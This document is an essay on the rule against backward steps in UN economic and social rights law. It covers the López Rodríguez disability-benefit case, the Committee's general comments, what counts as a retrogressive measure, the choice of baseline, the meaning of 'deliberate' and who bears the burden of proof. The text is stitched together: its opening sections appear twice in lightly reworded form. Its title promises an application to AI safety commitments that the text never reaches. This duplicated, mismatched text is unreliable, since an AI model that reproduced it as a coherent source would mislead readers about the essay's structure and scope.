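# Justified retrogression tests in economic and social rights law, and their possible use for AI safety commitments

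## The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and its rule on backward steps

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), in force since 1976, is a treaty that commits States to realizing rights including those to work, social security, food, housing, health and education. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR), a body of independent experts, monitors how States carry it out. When a State lowers its protection of one of these rights, which lawyers call a retrogressive measure, the Committee presumes a breach unless the State can justify the step.

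Miguel Ángel López Rodríguez, a Spanish prisoner with a disability, received a disability benefit of €301.55 a month, which Spain granted because he was in need, not because he had paid contributions. In March 2006 the regional government of Andalusia cut the benefit to €147.71, counting the cost of his food and housing in Seville prison as income. One Spanish court restored the full amount, but higher courts reversed that decision, and he complained to the Committee. *Communication No. 1/2013* (2016) found no violation. The Committee reasoned that Spanish law authorized the cut, that protecting public money was a proper aim once his needs had changed, and that he had offered no evidence that he or his family could no longer meet their basic needs.

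So a State may sometimes take back part of what a person already has. But this case was fairly easy, because the prison was supplying in kind much of what the benefit had paid for, and the Committee asked only whether the cut was lawful, reasonable and proportionate, without treating it as retrogressive. A harder question is when the Covenant allows a government short of money to halve the disability benefit for everybody and put nothing in its place.

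### What States undertake in Article 2(1)

Article 2(1) governs what a State owes under all the articles on particular rights. Each State undertakes "to take steps", "to the maximum of its available resources", "with a view ..." of the rights. The Committee explained these phrases in General Comment No. 3 (1990), one of the documents in which it sets out how it reads the treaty.

The duty to take steps applies immediately and is not limited by time or money. The Committee supported this reading by citing the French text, in which States promise to act, and the Spanish text, in which they promise to adopt measures. Full realization of the rights may take decades, but a State must begin within a reasonably short time after the Covenant enters into force for it, and its steps must be deliberate, concrete and targeted at that goal. Each State chooses its own means, particularly legislation, but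 the Committee reserved the final decision on whether those means were appropriate.

"Available resources" covers more than the money a finance ministry has set aside. The Committee also includes what a State can obtain through international assistance. Aoife Nolan and Mira Dutschke (2010), in *Article 2(1) ICESCR and states parties' obligations*, add human, organisational and scientific resources, and conclude that the existing budget does not determine what is available. A minister who defends a benefit cut by pointing to an empty budget line has not shown that the State lacks resources, because the government chose how much to put on that line.

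The words "achieving progressively" make allowance for poverty, since few countries can secure all these rights quickly. The Committee accepted the phrase as "a necessary flexibility device", but read it together with the treaty's purpose and concluded that States must move towards full realization "as expeditiously and effectively as possible". This duty is called progressive realization. How fast a State must move depends on its resources, so a rich country may be in breach with a level of health care that would be acceptable in a poor one.

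By contrast, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which the General Assembly adopted in the same resolution, requires each State "to respect and to ensure" the rights, without mentioning resources or time. Each State must also give victims of violations an effective remedy. A government may suspend some of the rights in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend others, such as the right not to be tortured.

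The standard under that treaty is fixed, so nobody needs to know how a State behaved last year to judge it today. Under the economic and social covenant, the standard varies with each country's means, and an outside body will find it hard to work out from first principles how large a disability benefit Spain owes in a given year. What Spain paid the year before is at least some evidence of what it can afford. I think the practical attraction of a rule on backward steps is that it lets such a body measure a State against its own record.

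## The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and its rule on backward steps

The United Nations adopted the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* in 1966, and it came into force in 1976. States that join the treaty undertake to realize rights to work, social security, food, housing, health and education, among others. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR), a body of independent experts, monitors how they carry it out. When a State lowers its protection of one of these rights, which lawyers call a retrogressive measure, the Committee presumes a breach unless the State can justify the measure.

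Miguel Ángel López Rodríguez, a Spanish prisoner with a disability, received a disability benefit of €301.55 a month, which Spain granted on the basis of need rather than contributions. In March 2006 the regional government of Andalusia cut it to €147.71 because Seville prison was feeding and housing him, and the government counted the cost of his keep as income. One Spanish court restored the full amount, higher courts reinstated the cut, and he complained to the Committee. In its decision, *Communication No. 1/2013* (2016), the Committee found no violation because Spanish law authorized the cut, protecting public money was a proper aim once his needs had changed, and he had offered no evidence that he or his family could no longer meet their basic needs.

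So a State may sometimes take back part of what a person already has. But this was a fairly easy case. The prison was supplying in kind much of what the benefit had paid for, and the Committee asked only whether the cut was lawful, reasonable and proportionate, without treating it as retrogressive. A harder question is when the Covenant allows a government short of money to halve the disability benefit for everybody without replacing what they lose.

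### What States undertake in Article 2(1)

Article 2(1) governs what a State owes under all the articles on particular rights. Each State undertakes "to take steps", "to the maximum of its available resources", "with a view ..." of the rights. The Committee explained these phrases in General Comment No. 3 (1990). General comments set out how the Committee reads the treaty.

The duty to take steps applies immediately and is not qualified by time or money. The Committee supported this reading by comparing the language versions: States promise "to act" in the French text and "to adopt measures" in the Spanish. Full realization may take decades, but a State must begin within a reasonably short time after the Covenant enters into force for it, and its steps must be deliberate, concrete and clearly aimed at that goal. Each State chooses its own means, particularly legislation, but the Committee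 reserved for itself the final decision on whether those means were appropriate.

"Available resources" covers more than the money a finance ministry has set aside. The Committee includes what a State can obtain from abroad through international assistance. Nolan and Dutschke (2010), in *Article 2(1) ICESCR and states parties' obligations*, add human, organisational and scientific resources, and conclude that existing allocations do not determine what is available. This matters for any benefit cut because the government chose how much to allocate to each budget line, so an empty line does not by itself show that the State ran out of means.

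The words "achieving progressively" allow for scarce resources, since few countries can secure all of these rights quickly. The Committee accepted the phrase as "a necessary flexibility device", but read it together with the treaty's purpose and concluded that States must move towards full realization "as expeditiously and effectively as possible". Lawyers call this duty progressive realization. How fast a State must move depends on its resources, so a level of health care that is respectable for a poor country may put a rich one in breach.

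States took on a different kind of duty in the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which the General Assembly adopted in the same resolution as the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Each State undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the rights and to give victims an effective remedy. This undertaking does not mention resources or gradual progress. A government may suspend some of the rights, but only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend others, such as the right not to be tortured.

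The standard under that treaty is fixed, so a State can be judged today without knowing how it behaved last year. Under the economic and social covenant, the standard varies with each country's means, and an outside body will find it hard to work out from first principles how large a disability benefit Spain owes in a given year. What Spain paid the year before is at least some evidence of what it can afford. This makes a rule on backward steps attractive in practice, because it measures a State against its own record.

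The Committee insisted in 1990 that the economic and social covenant also contains immediate duties. States must guarantee the rights without discrimination from the start, and the Committee thought that courts in many countries could directly apply several provisions, including those on equal pay, trade unions and free primary education.

### One sentence in 1990

The Covenant has no article on backward steps, though a few provisions come near. Article 4 allows a State to limit the rights only by law, only so far as the nature of the rights permits, and solely to promote the general welfare, but it applies to every limitation, whether or not people used to enjoy more. Article 5(2) bars a State from cutting back rights that already exist in its own law on the pretext that the Covenant does not recognize them, or recognizes them to a lesser extent. It does not cover a government that cuts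 because it is short of money. Article 11(1) contains a right to "the continuous improvement of living conditions", and Article 13 makes a similar promise about the material conditions of teachers, but neither has a test to apply when conditions get worse.

The rule comes from the last sentence of paragraph 9 of General Comment No. 3. The Committee had just told States to move quickly, and it added that "any deliberately retrogressive measures" would require "the most careful consideration". A State would also have to justify them fully by reference to all the Covenant rights taken together, and in the context of the full use of its maximum available resources.

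Nolan and Dutschke regard the prohibition on backward steps as implicit in progressive realization, which would make it an interpretation of the Covenant rather than new law. It is hard to see how a State that has promised to advance towards a goal could be free to abandon it at will. But the duty to advance depends on resources, which can shrink, so an absolute ban would demand more than States promised in Article 2(1). A ban that allows backward steps with a good enough justification fits the text better, and that is roughly what the Committee wrote.

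The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote little about backward steps in General Comment No. 3. In *Unwinding retrogression*, a study of how the Committee has used the rule, Ben Warwick (2019) counted 47 words on retrogression, against 255 on the minimum core in the next paragraph. He thinks the sentence on backward steps could be read as little more than stern words to States that were moving too slowly. Gómez Isa (2015), in *The Reversibility of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in Crisis Context*, traces the General Comment to the Limburg Principles, which a group of experts, including several Committee members, had drawn up at a meeting in Maastricht a few years earlier.

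The Committee used the word "regressive" in its findings on Finland in 1992 and on Mali in 1994, but according to Warwick the rule itself went unused until 1999, when the Committee included it in General Comment No. 13, on education. The Committee then included it in every general comment up to the time of his article except No. 20, on non-discrimination.

The wording changed as it spread, and Warwick found nine versions. Some differ only slightly, but others differ on points that could decide a case. In 1990 the Committee did not say who must prove what. It later placed the burden of proof on the State, and in General Comment No. 19 (2008), on social security, it added a list of conditions for judging the State's reasons. Warwick also found backward steps described in one place as "prohibited", in another as subject to a "strong presumption", and elsewhere as something that can be "inevitable".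 A government asking whether it may halve a benefit will therefore get a somewhat different answer depending on which general comment it consults.

### The minimum core

Paragraph 10 of General Comment No. 3 also bears on cuts. In it, the Committee held that every State has a minimum core obligation to secure at least the "minimum essential levels" of each right. If any significant number of people in a country lack essential food, essential primary health care, basic shelter and housing, or the most basic education, the State is on the face of it failing in its obligations. The Committee argued that without this minimum the Covenant would lose most of its point, since a State could put off everything in the name of gradual progress.

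In 1990 a State could still plead lack of resources for failing to meet its minimum obligations if it demonstrated that it had made every effort to use all the resources at its disposal to meet them as a matter of priority. The Committee also held that even in a severe recession a State can and must protect vulnerable people through relatively low-cost targeted programmes.

By 2002 the Committee had taken a stricter position. In General Comment No. 15, on water, it held that a State can never justify failing to meet its core obligations, and that a backward step incompatible with them is a violation. Gómez Isa concludes that the Committee now absolutely prohibits any regression that reaches the essential level of a right. A State that has spent everything it has would therefore have a defence under the 1990 text but not under the 2002 one. The difference will not matter for most benefit cuts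 in richer countries, because they leave people above the essential level and the ordinary rule applies.

### How much a general comment weighs

General comments do not by themselves bind States. The treaty does not mention the Committee. Under Articles 16 and 17, States submit their reports to the United Nations for the Economic and Social Council, which set up the Committee by a resolution in 1985. By contrast, Article 28 of the civil and political covenant establishes that treaty's supervisory committee. The Committee also cannot amend the treaty. Under Article 29, the General Assembly must approve an amendment and two thirds of the parties must accept it, and it then binds only those that accepted it. A general comment therefore cannot create a new duty. The Committee can at most persuade governments and courts that Article 2(1) already contained the duty.

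It has had some success. The Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), an advocacy group, describes general comments as "official guidance and interpretation", and the Committee uses them that way. In the López Rodríguez decision, it relies heavily on General Comment No. 19 to explain the right to social security. Governments' own reports are stronger evidence. Warwick cites Croatia, Jamaica and Kenya among the governments whose reports treat the 1990 sentence as a prohibition on backward steps.

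Other governments are warier. When the Committee met States in February 2026, one speaker said that general comments should not interpret the Covenant "in an expansive manner", according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States* (2026). This objection is weak against the basic idea that a State must justify going backwards, because that idea follows closely from the promise to go forwards. It is stronger against the detailed conditions in later versions of the rule, which have much less support in the treaty's wording.

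### Two routes of review

The Committee can examine a cut when a State reports to it or when a person complains. Reporting is the older route and covers every party to the Covenant. After the State submits a report, the Committee sends it a list of issues. The Committee then questions the government's delegation and publishes its findings and recommendations, called concluding observations. Three of the recommendations call for action within 24 months. Nolan and Dutschke note that in such reviews the Committee has identified backward steps in falling health spending in Algeria, education cuts in Senegal and successive restrictions on social security in Canada.

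This route is slow. Reviews should take place every five years, but Warwick calculated that an average of 9.7 years had passed between the two most recent reviews of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich States. The Committee then has about six hours with each delegation. Its preparatory lists of issues suggest that it seldom spends this time on retrogression. Warwick found explicit questions about possibly retrogressive measures in three of the 207 lists he could consult. The United Nations' cash shortage has since made matters worse, cutting the Committee's meeting time by over 30 per cent in 2025. UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026) records that the Committee completed reviews of four States in February 2026, while 21 others had yet to submit even a first report, 15 of them more than ten years late.

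Individual complaints became possible on 5 May 2013, when the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty, entered into force. A person must normally go through the domestic courts first, and the State must have joined the Protocol. By February 2026, only 31 of the Covenant's 173 parties had done so. López Rodríguez's complaint narrowly qualified. Andalusia had cut his benefit seven years before the Protocol took effect for Spain, but he was still receiving the reduced amount, and Spain did not object to the timing.

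The Committee decided its first complaint in 2015, in favour of a woman in Spain who faced the auction of her home, as UN Geneva's *Spain Violated the Rights of a Woman Whose House Risks Being Auctioned* reports. By February 2026 it had adopted 236 final decisions, discontinuing the case in 180 and finding a violation in 22. Most of its cases concern housing, as did all 42 decisions of the February 2026 session.

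Backward steps have come up less often. Warwick found a mention of retrogression in only one of the first five complaints that the Committee decided on their substance. In that case, *Djazia and Bellili v Spain* (2017), the applicant had sought social housing without success for twelve years. He thought the Committee handled the rule more rigorously there than it ever had before.

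## What counts as a retrogressive measure

The rule applies only to retrogressive measures, but the Committee has never defined the term clearly. Warwick (2025), in *Finding the Essence of Non-Retrogression*, calls the picture that has built up since 1990 "at best, intricate and, at worst, incoherent".

Lawyers define retrogressive measures in different ways. Christian Courtis, a human rights lawyer, counts any measure that "suppresses, restricts or limits" what legislation already guarantees (*Standards to Make ESC Rights Justiciable*, 2009). Magdalena Sepúlveda, whose definition Nolan and Dutschke adopt, requires a drop in people's enjoyment of their rights that results from an intentional decision by the State. Suppose a government leaves its disability benefit law alone but closes half the offices where people apply. Courtis's definition would probably not cover the closures, because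 the legal entitlement is unchanged, but Sepúlveda's would if fewer people then received the benefit.

### The legal guarantee and what people enjoy

*Two steps forward, no steps back?* (Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of retrogression. Normative retrogression occurs when the State reduces a legal guarantee. Empirical retrogression occurs when people enjoy less of a right in practice, regardless of what is guaranteed in law. Warwick illustrates the difference with social housing. A government that repeals a law guaranteeing such housing commits normative retrogression immediately, even if nobody has yet lost a home. If it keeps the law but need outgrows the housing stock, the retrogression is empirical, because a smaller share of the people who need a home can get one.

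A lawyer can prove a repeal by comparing the old text with the new one. Courtis points out that lawyers already make such comparisons in other areas of law, for example when a criminal court applies the milder of two successive laws. The comparison can be made before any harm occurs, so a parliamentary committee could assess a bill before it passes.

Proving the housing shortage takes much longer. A claimant would need figures on rising need and waiting lists, and perhaps evidence of whether the people waiting had found somewhere else to live, and would then have to show that the government was to blame. Gómez Isa notes that States' reports to the Committee rarely contain data of the necessary quality. A government has little reason to collect figures that would embarrass it, so campaign groups tend to have to do it, and the decline continues while they gather evidence.

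Budget figures alone can suggest progress while outcomes get worse, as happened in Northern Ireland. The United Nations' *Realizing Human Rights Through Government Budgets* (2017) recounts a study by Queen's University Belfast of the years 2003 to 2008. Public spending on housing and community amenities rose in all but one of those years, yet waiting lists for social housing and the number of households at risk of homelessness both grew. The UN guide discusses the case under the heading of retrogression but concludes only that the government failed to achieve progress. This caution seems sensible, because the longer waiting lists do not by themselves show how much of the growth came from the government's policy shift towards home ownership and how much from, say, rising house prices.

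Retrogression is easier to prove from a legal text than from its effects, so Warwick thinks anyone with a choice should present a complaint as normative retrogression, even if they are already suffering from the cut. He worries that the Committee could condemn a law that nobody enforced, while passing over real losses because they had not yet lasted long enough or spread widely enough to count as proof. Warwick treats *Djazia and Bellili v Spain* as an easy case of empirical retrogression, but even there *Litigation on the Progressive Realisation of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (Casla, Ponce and colleagues, 2025) traces the backward step to an identifiable act, the sale of public housing in Madrid.

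Warwick proposes sorting backward steps into measures and effects. A measure is any State action that an assessor can judge on paper, including a statute, a budget or an administrative policy. An effect is a documented worsening in people's lives. If normative retrogression covers only law, the Committee has to wait for evidence of harm before it can object to a drastic cut in a housing budget. Under Warwick's approach, it could examine the cut immediately. He also wants the Committee to accept testimony from people who are becoming worse off, as well as forecasts, which would make effects easier to prove.

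This seems right for large cuts. But a budget is harder to interpret than a statute, and the more the Committee relies on predicted harm, the more its decisions will depend on whose forecast it believes.

### Four harder cases

In 2012 the Committee expressed concern that Spain had adopted "regressive measures" by raising university tuition fees, which put access at risk for disadvantaged people. Comparing the fee rules before and after the change is simple, and the result is unfavourable to Spain because Article 13 of the Covenant calls for the progressive introduction of free higher education. Showing an effect on access would require tracking enrolment among poorer students for several years and separating the effect of the fees from the recession's other effects on families. Comparing fees alone could also mislead if a State had raised grants for poorer students at the same time. Warwick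 adds that, because the Committee wrote "regressive", it is unclear whether it meant to invoke the rule on retrogression.

Warwick agrees with earlier writers on human rights and budgets that it can also be retrogressive for a government to withdraw money it has promised but not yet paid. But he thinks a claimant could realistically challenge the withdrawal only as a measure, since it would be almost impossible to prove that people now enjoy less because of a cancelled promise. In a Canadian case described by Nolan and Dutschke, Newfoundland agreed to raise pay in mostly female jobs to the level of comparable male jobs, then passed a law cancelling the agreement. They consider this clearly retrogressive, although Canada's Supreme Court upheld the law as a proportionate response to a fiscal crisis. The agreement was binding on the province, so the law took an entitlement away from the women.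 A promise in a minister's speech creates no entitlement, and if withdrawing it counted as retrogressive, ministers would have a good reason to avoid making promises.

When a new law replaces an old one, an assessor can conclude little from the repeal alone. Courtis describes a 1995 Argentine statute on workplace accidents. Previously, an injured worker could either take a fixed payment without proving fault or sue for full compensation, which required proving negligence. The statute created an insurance scheme run by private companies and removed the option to sue. Argentina's Supreme Court held in 2004 that this was retrogressive because workers had lost the right to full compensation. One could object that a reliable insurance payment may be worth more to most workers than an uncertain lawsuit. Courts will often disagree about replacements because some judges look at the particular entitlement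 that was lost and others at the overall value of the two systems.

A budget can also fall without any loss to the people it serves. If a health ministry buys the same medicines for less, patients are no worse off, and the UN guide classes wasteful spending as a failure to use the maximum available resources. Under the guide, a government may also close a programme once the need for it has ended. But a government can describe an ordinary cut as an efficiency, so one that relies on this argument should be able to show that it has preserved the service. In Melghat, a poor tribal area of the Indian state of Maharashtra, independent evaluators found that a health counselling programme had increased patient numbers by 13 per cent while spending rose by less than 5 per cent. The authorities ended the programme in early 2010 without explanation, and that December the High Court in Mumbai ordered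 them to continue it.

Nolan and Dutschke count "unjustified reductions" in spending on economic and social rights as budgetary retrogression where the State does not adequately compensate the people who lose. But if a cut is retrogressive only when it is unjustified, a claimant has to defeat the State's justification before the State has any duty to offer one. In *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* (2025), Warwick instead separates the prohibition on backward steps from the criteria for permitting some of them. On that approach, a saving that leaves services intact is not retrogressive, but the State must try to justify a cut that closes clinics to pay off debt, because that cut is retrogressive.

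### Two meanings of "deliberate"

General Comment No. 3 covers only "deliberately retrogressive measures", and the Committee has never explained what the State must have done deliberately. It may be enough that the State chose the measure, even if it did not intend the harm, or the State may have to have chosen to go backwards. Warwick thinks the second reading fits the Committee's words more naturally, and he finds some agreement on it among scholars.

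British austerity shows why the meaning of "deliberate" matters. From 2009, the United Kingdom cut spending through legislation, policy and budgets. Warwick considers the damage clear, both from the closure of public services and from the knock-on effects on the economy. Nobody doubts that the government chose these policies, so if "deliberate" means only that, the presumption applies and the government must justify them. But the government maintained that austerity was justified and disputed the evidence of harm, and Warwick knows of no public evidence that it intended to lower living standards. The rule would therefore not cover these cuts if it required an intention to go backwards, however much people lost.

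The Committee has not settled who must prove that a measure was deliberate, so the task will probably fall to claimants or to the Committee itself. Ministers rarely announce that they wish to reduce people's rights. Warwick asks whether it would be enough that a campaign group had warned the minister, or that somebody had raised the harm in parliament. Either would help to show that the government knew the harm was likely, which is different from wanting it. Knowledge seems a sensible standard because it would cover an austerity budget whose effects experts had predicted, and a claimant could prove knowledge from documents.

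The scholarly support for the stricter meaning is also weaker than it looks. Warwick relies on Sepúlveda's phrase "intentional decision", but a government can make a decision intentionally without intending its consequences. In 2011, Sepúlveda reported to the UN Human Rights Council as its independent expert on extreme poverty. Her report gave an example of a retrogressive measure as a policy or law with a "direct or collateral negative effect" on people's enjoyment of their rights, and collateral harm is usually unintended.

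The looser meaning has the opposite weakness, because it excludes very little. Warwick finds it hard to think of a measure that is not deliberate, since international law attributes even the acts of junior officials to the State. The looser meaning does exclude events that no government chose. The University of Nottingham and the EHRC, Britain's equality commission, explain in *Episode 5* (2017) that natural disasters, conflicts and economic emergencies can make backward steps unavoidable. A government does not choose the earthquake that destroys a hospital, though it does choose whether to rebuild. The unchanged housing law is a less clear case. The government has done nothing new, but if it passes a housing budget every year knowing that the waiting list is growing, it has arguably chosen the result.

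Warwick also finds it odd that the test counts deliberate action against a State but careful consideration in its favour. A government that examines the alternatives and commissions an impact study thereby proves that its cut was deliberate. These are consistent if deliberateness only brings a measure under the rule, and careful consideration then helps to justify it. But if the rule requires that the State intended to go backwards, governments have a reason not to study the consequences, because doing so creates evidence against them and makes it harder to say that they did not intend the harm.

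### The choice of baseline

An assessor also has to decide what level to measure the decline from. Last year's level is the easiest to find and works well enough for a single large cut, but it works badly for a series of small ones. A government that trims a benefit by 3 per cent a year takes away about a quarter of it in ten years, although each annual comparison shows a drop of only 3 per cent.

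This matters most where only large reductions count as retrogression. Courtis reports that Belgium's Court of Arbitration interprets Article 23 of the Belgian constitution as forbidding a "significant" retrogression from the protection that legislation offered when the article entered into force. Because that date is fixed, small cuts add up until they become significant, but the State can remove any protection it has added since then without a breach.

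Measuring against the best level ever reached would also protect later gains, but it would require the State to maintain every temporary peak. If the State had expanded food aid after a flood, the exception for needs that have ended would allow it to withdraw the extra aid. If it had spent freely during a boom, it would have to argue that it no longer had the resources.

A trend-based baseline is more demanding still. The Committee expects spending on Covenant rights to grow in proportion to any overall increase in resources. According to the UN guide, this means that if the whole budget grows by 5 per cent, spending on areas such as health, education and water should also grow by at least 5 per cent. A health budget that grew by 3 per cent would then fall short, even if it had never been higher.

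The purpose of the rule determines whether that is retrogression or merely slow progress. Warwick describes one model in which "retrogression" means failing to progress fast enough, and another in which it means roughly the opposite of progress. The trend fits the first model. But States already have a separate duty to make progress, so there is little need to extend the term to a slowdown.

Inflation complicates all of these baselines. South Africa introduced a child support grant of R100 a month in 1998. By 2000 two civil society groups had found that inflation had reduced its value, and in July 2001 the government raised it to R110. Nolan and Dutschke describe a related problem with the income limit for applicants, which stayed at its 1998 level, so new applicants had to be poorer in real terms each year to qualify. The government agreed to change the limit after applicants went to court.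 In both cases, protection measured by purchasing power shrank every year that prices rose and the rules stayed the same, even though the sums written in the rules did not fall. Purchasing power is the better baseline because the grant exists to pay for what children need. It also helps with the problem of evidence, since an assessor can calculate the loss from a price index without a long study of people's lives.

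Whether a measure counts as retrogressive also depends on whose position the assessor compares. In 1997 Portugal replaced a flat-rate family allowance with one that fell as a family's resources rose, and some better-off families lost it entirely. The government did not consider this retrogressive, because it had given priority to the poorest. But it was a backward step for the families who lost the allowance, and it would be more candid to defend it as a justified one. The United Nations acknowledges that moving money from well-served areas to neglected ones may similarly be retrogressive for people in the areas that lose funding.

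A critic could object that any baseline protects whatever happens to exist. Present spending may favour cities over villages, or reflect decades of successful lobbying, and a rule against going backwards gives the people who benefit from that spending a claim that people who never received anything do not have. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop most reform. The Belgian court accepted that comparing people's position under old and new law would ordinarily "make impossible all modification of legislation", although it went on to make that comparison under Article 23.

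The main reply is that the test requires a State to give reasons and does not forbid change. A government that moves money to neglected areas has a strong reason, since the Covenant prohibits discrimination. Courts have also accepted more contestable reasons. According to Courtis, Colombia's Constitutional Court presumes against backward steps, but in 2004 it upheld a law that weakened workers' protection against dismissal in order to reduce unemployment. The court found that the legislature had considered the alternatives and that the changes were proportionate.

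This answers most of the objection, but justifying a cut takes time and invites litigation, and only a State that has provided something bears that burden. A State that never introduced a disability benefit still owes progress towards social security, but it has no earlier benefit law against which its current law can be compared. It may well face less trouble than a State that introduced a generous benefit and later reduced it, so a cautious finance minister might conclude that it is safer not to introduce the benefit.

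## The presumption against retrogression and who must prove what

A presumption is something a decision-maker must assume until somebody shows otherwise. Criminal courts presume that the accused is innocent, so a prosecutor who produces no evidence loses. The presumption against retrogression works in two stages. Somebody first has to show that the State took a retrogressive measure. The Committee then assumes that the measure breached the Covenant unless the State can justify it.

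### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers use the phrase "burden of proof" for two duties. A party with the burden of production must put forward some evidence on a point. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker, and loses the point if the decision-maker is undecided at the end.

Suppose a government halves its disability benefit and a woman who receives it complains to the Committee. She produces the old law and the new one, which is enough to show a backward step. The two sides then dispute whether the government considered other ways of saving the money, such as ending a tax relief. Neither side may have any evidence on this. The finance ministry may produce a two-page memo that rejects the idea in one sentence, so the Committee cannot tell whether anybody studied it. Or the ministry may produce a full study that convinces the Committee. The table shows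 who wins the point in each situation.

| Evidence that the government considered alternatives | The woman must produce evidence and persuade | The government must produce evidence, but the woman must persuade | The government must produce evidence and persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Government | Woman | Woman |
| A short memo that leaves the Committee undecided | Government | Government | Woman |
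| A full study that convinces the Committee | Government | Government | Government |

The government's conduct is the same within each row. A government with no evidence loses under any rule that requires it to produce some. One with a short memo loses only if it must also persuade. A government that did the work properly wins under all three rules, so the burden should not worry it much.

Warwick points out that the Committee has never explained which of these burdens it places on the State. He also doubts that anyone can separate them neatly in human rights cases, where questions of fact and law overlap. For example, whether a two-page memo amounts to careful consideration depends partly on what officials did and partly on how much care the Covenant demands. But the choice of burden could still decide many cases, because a government can usually produce some memo as evidence.

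### Five questions from one sentence

In General Comment No. 3, the Committee required careful consideration and full justification for any deliberately retrogressive measure, and did not explain how anyone should apply this. Warwick breaks the sentence down into five questions, which an assessor would take in order:

1. Is the measure a backward step (or perhaps a failure to advance)?
2. Is the State using the maximum of its available resources?
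3. Did the State take the measure deliberately?
4. Did the State consider the measure carefully first?
5. Can the State justify the measure by reference to all the Covenant rights taken together?

In the disability example, comparing the two laws shows whether the government took a backward step. It is much harder to establish whether the government was using all its available resources, since these include what it could have raised in tax or obtained from abroad. If it was not, it may also have breached its separate duty to do so. The rule applies only if the government acted deliberately. In that case, the cut is unlawful unless the government both considered it carefully and can justify it, for example by showing that the savings kept hospitals open.

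The Committee did not specify who must answer each question, so Warwick expects that in practice the woman, or a campaign group helping her, would have to do it. Showing that a measure was deliberate would often be easy, because ministers' statements and the legislation itself will show it. But she would also have to prove that officials had not considered the cut carefully, and the ministry holds any papers that could show this.

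The 1990 sentence can be read more generously. It calls for justification, and only the State is in a position to justify its own measure. The Committee also included full use of resources in that justification, whereas Warwick's list treats it as a separate, earlier requirement. On this reading, the woman would have to prove only the backward step and perhaps that it was deliberate, which is close to what the Committee later wrote.

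### What General Comment No. 19 assigns to the State

CESCR placed a burden of proof on States as early as *General Comment No. 13* (1999). Paragraph 42 of its *General Comment No. 19* (2008), on social security, contains a much fuller version, which begins with "a strong presumption" that the Covenant prohibits retrogressive measures. A State that deliberately takes such a measure must prove that it first gave the most careful consideration to all alternatives, and that the measure is justified in light of all the Covenant rights and the full use of its maximum available resources.

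The State therefore has to answer three of Warwick's five questions, those about resources, careful consideration and justification. Once the woman has shown the cut, the finance ministry has to give its reasons, so she no longer needs to find out what it studied.

The Committee left open who must prove that a backward step occurred and that it was deliberate. It makes sense for the claimant to prove the backward step, since otherwise a State would have to defend every measure that somebody disliked. Deliberateness is harder to assign, because a claimant who must prove that the government intended to reduce people's rights may well fail before the burden shifts to the State.

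Paragraph 42 also lists six factors that the Committee "will look carefully at", including whether the affected groups took part in the decision. Warwick treats these as matters for the State to prove, but the wording is less clear. The Committee did not specify, for example, whether a claimant must show that a cut was discriminatory or the State must show that it was not.

Warwick worries that the additional factors will make retrogression harder to establish. On paper they give the Committee more grounds for finding against a State, but he thinks the Committee rarely works through the steps and tends to weigh everything together at the end. The additions make the State's position harder if it must prove every item, but they hurt the claimant if the Committee does not hold the State to that burden and she has to supply the evidence herself.

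The position is less clear for cuts that take people below the minimum core. In paragraph 64 of the same general comment, the Committee lists retrogressive measures incompatible with core obligations as examples of violations, and mentions no exception. Yet in paragraph 60 it lets a State attribute a failure to meet those obligations to a lack of resources, if the State demonstrates that it made every effort to meet them as a priority. Under either paragraph, a State that makes such a cut without explaining it is in violation.

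### Why the burden falls on the State

Warwick thinks a demanding burden of proof on States is easy to justify because they have more information than the people who challenge them, and often have large teams of analysts. Somebody living on a disability benefit cannot commission a forecast of how much ending a tax relief would raise, but the finance ministry may already have one. The burden also gives officials a reason to study the alternatives before making cuts, because they will lose a later challenge if they have no evidence that they did.

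It could also encourage a ministry to commission a study to support a decision it has already made. This is a good reason to require the State to persuade the Committee and not merely produce evidence, because the Committee could then reject a study it did not believe.

Christian Courtis argues that backward steps should face "heightened scrutiny". The Committee may have meant something similar by a "strong" presumption, but Warwick notes that it has barely explained the word. "Strong" could mean that the State must meet a high standard of proof, so the Committee has to be very sure that the ministry studied the tax relief. Or it could mean that the Committee should show little deference and decide for itself whether the ministry had good reasons for keeping the relief.

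The wording has not settled since. By 2025, *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* counted ten versions of the rule, one more than Warwick had found in 2019. In Warwick's view, this lack of clarity has damaged the rule's credibility and made it harder to enforce.

### Reasonableness and the choice of policies

When the Committee decides individual complaints, it must also apply Article 8(4) of the Optional Protocol, which is more favourable to States. The article requires the Committee to "consider the reasonableness of the steps taken" by the State, and to bear in mind that a State may choose from a range of possible policies. Warwick describes the provision as a key reassurance to governments.

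While States were still negotiating the Protocol, CESCR (2007) issued a statement on how it would judge complaints about resources. It kept the burden of proof on the State for any retrogressive step. If a State pleaded lack of resources, the Committee would consider its level of development, whether it was in recession, and whether it had other serious claims on its money, such as those arising from a natural disaster. It would also ask whether the State had looked for low-cost options or refused foreign help without sufficient reason. But the Committee promised always to respect the "margin of appreciation", the room that international bodies leave States to choose measures suited to their circumstances.

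The burden of proof is mostly compatible with the reasonableness standard, because the burden determines who must prove the case and the standard determines what they must prove. In the disability example, the government has to persuade the Committee that halving the benefit was reasonable, even if the Committee would have preferred to end the tax relief. The Committee should probably accept the decision if the ministry compared the options and had sensible reasons for its choice, but it has much less reason to defer if there is no sign that the ministry compared anything.

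However, the margin of appreciation conflicts with another question the Committee proposed to ask in the 2007 statement, which is whether the State had adopted the option that "least restricts Covenant rights". A State that must always take the least harmful option cannot choose among several reasonable ones. Perhaps the margin should cover only choices between policies that would do roughly equal harm.

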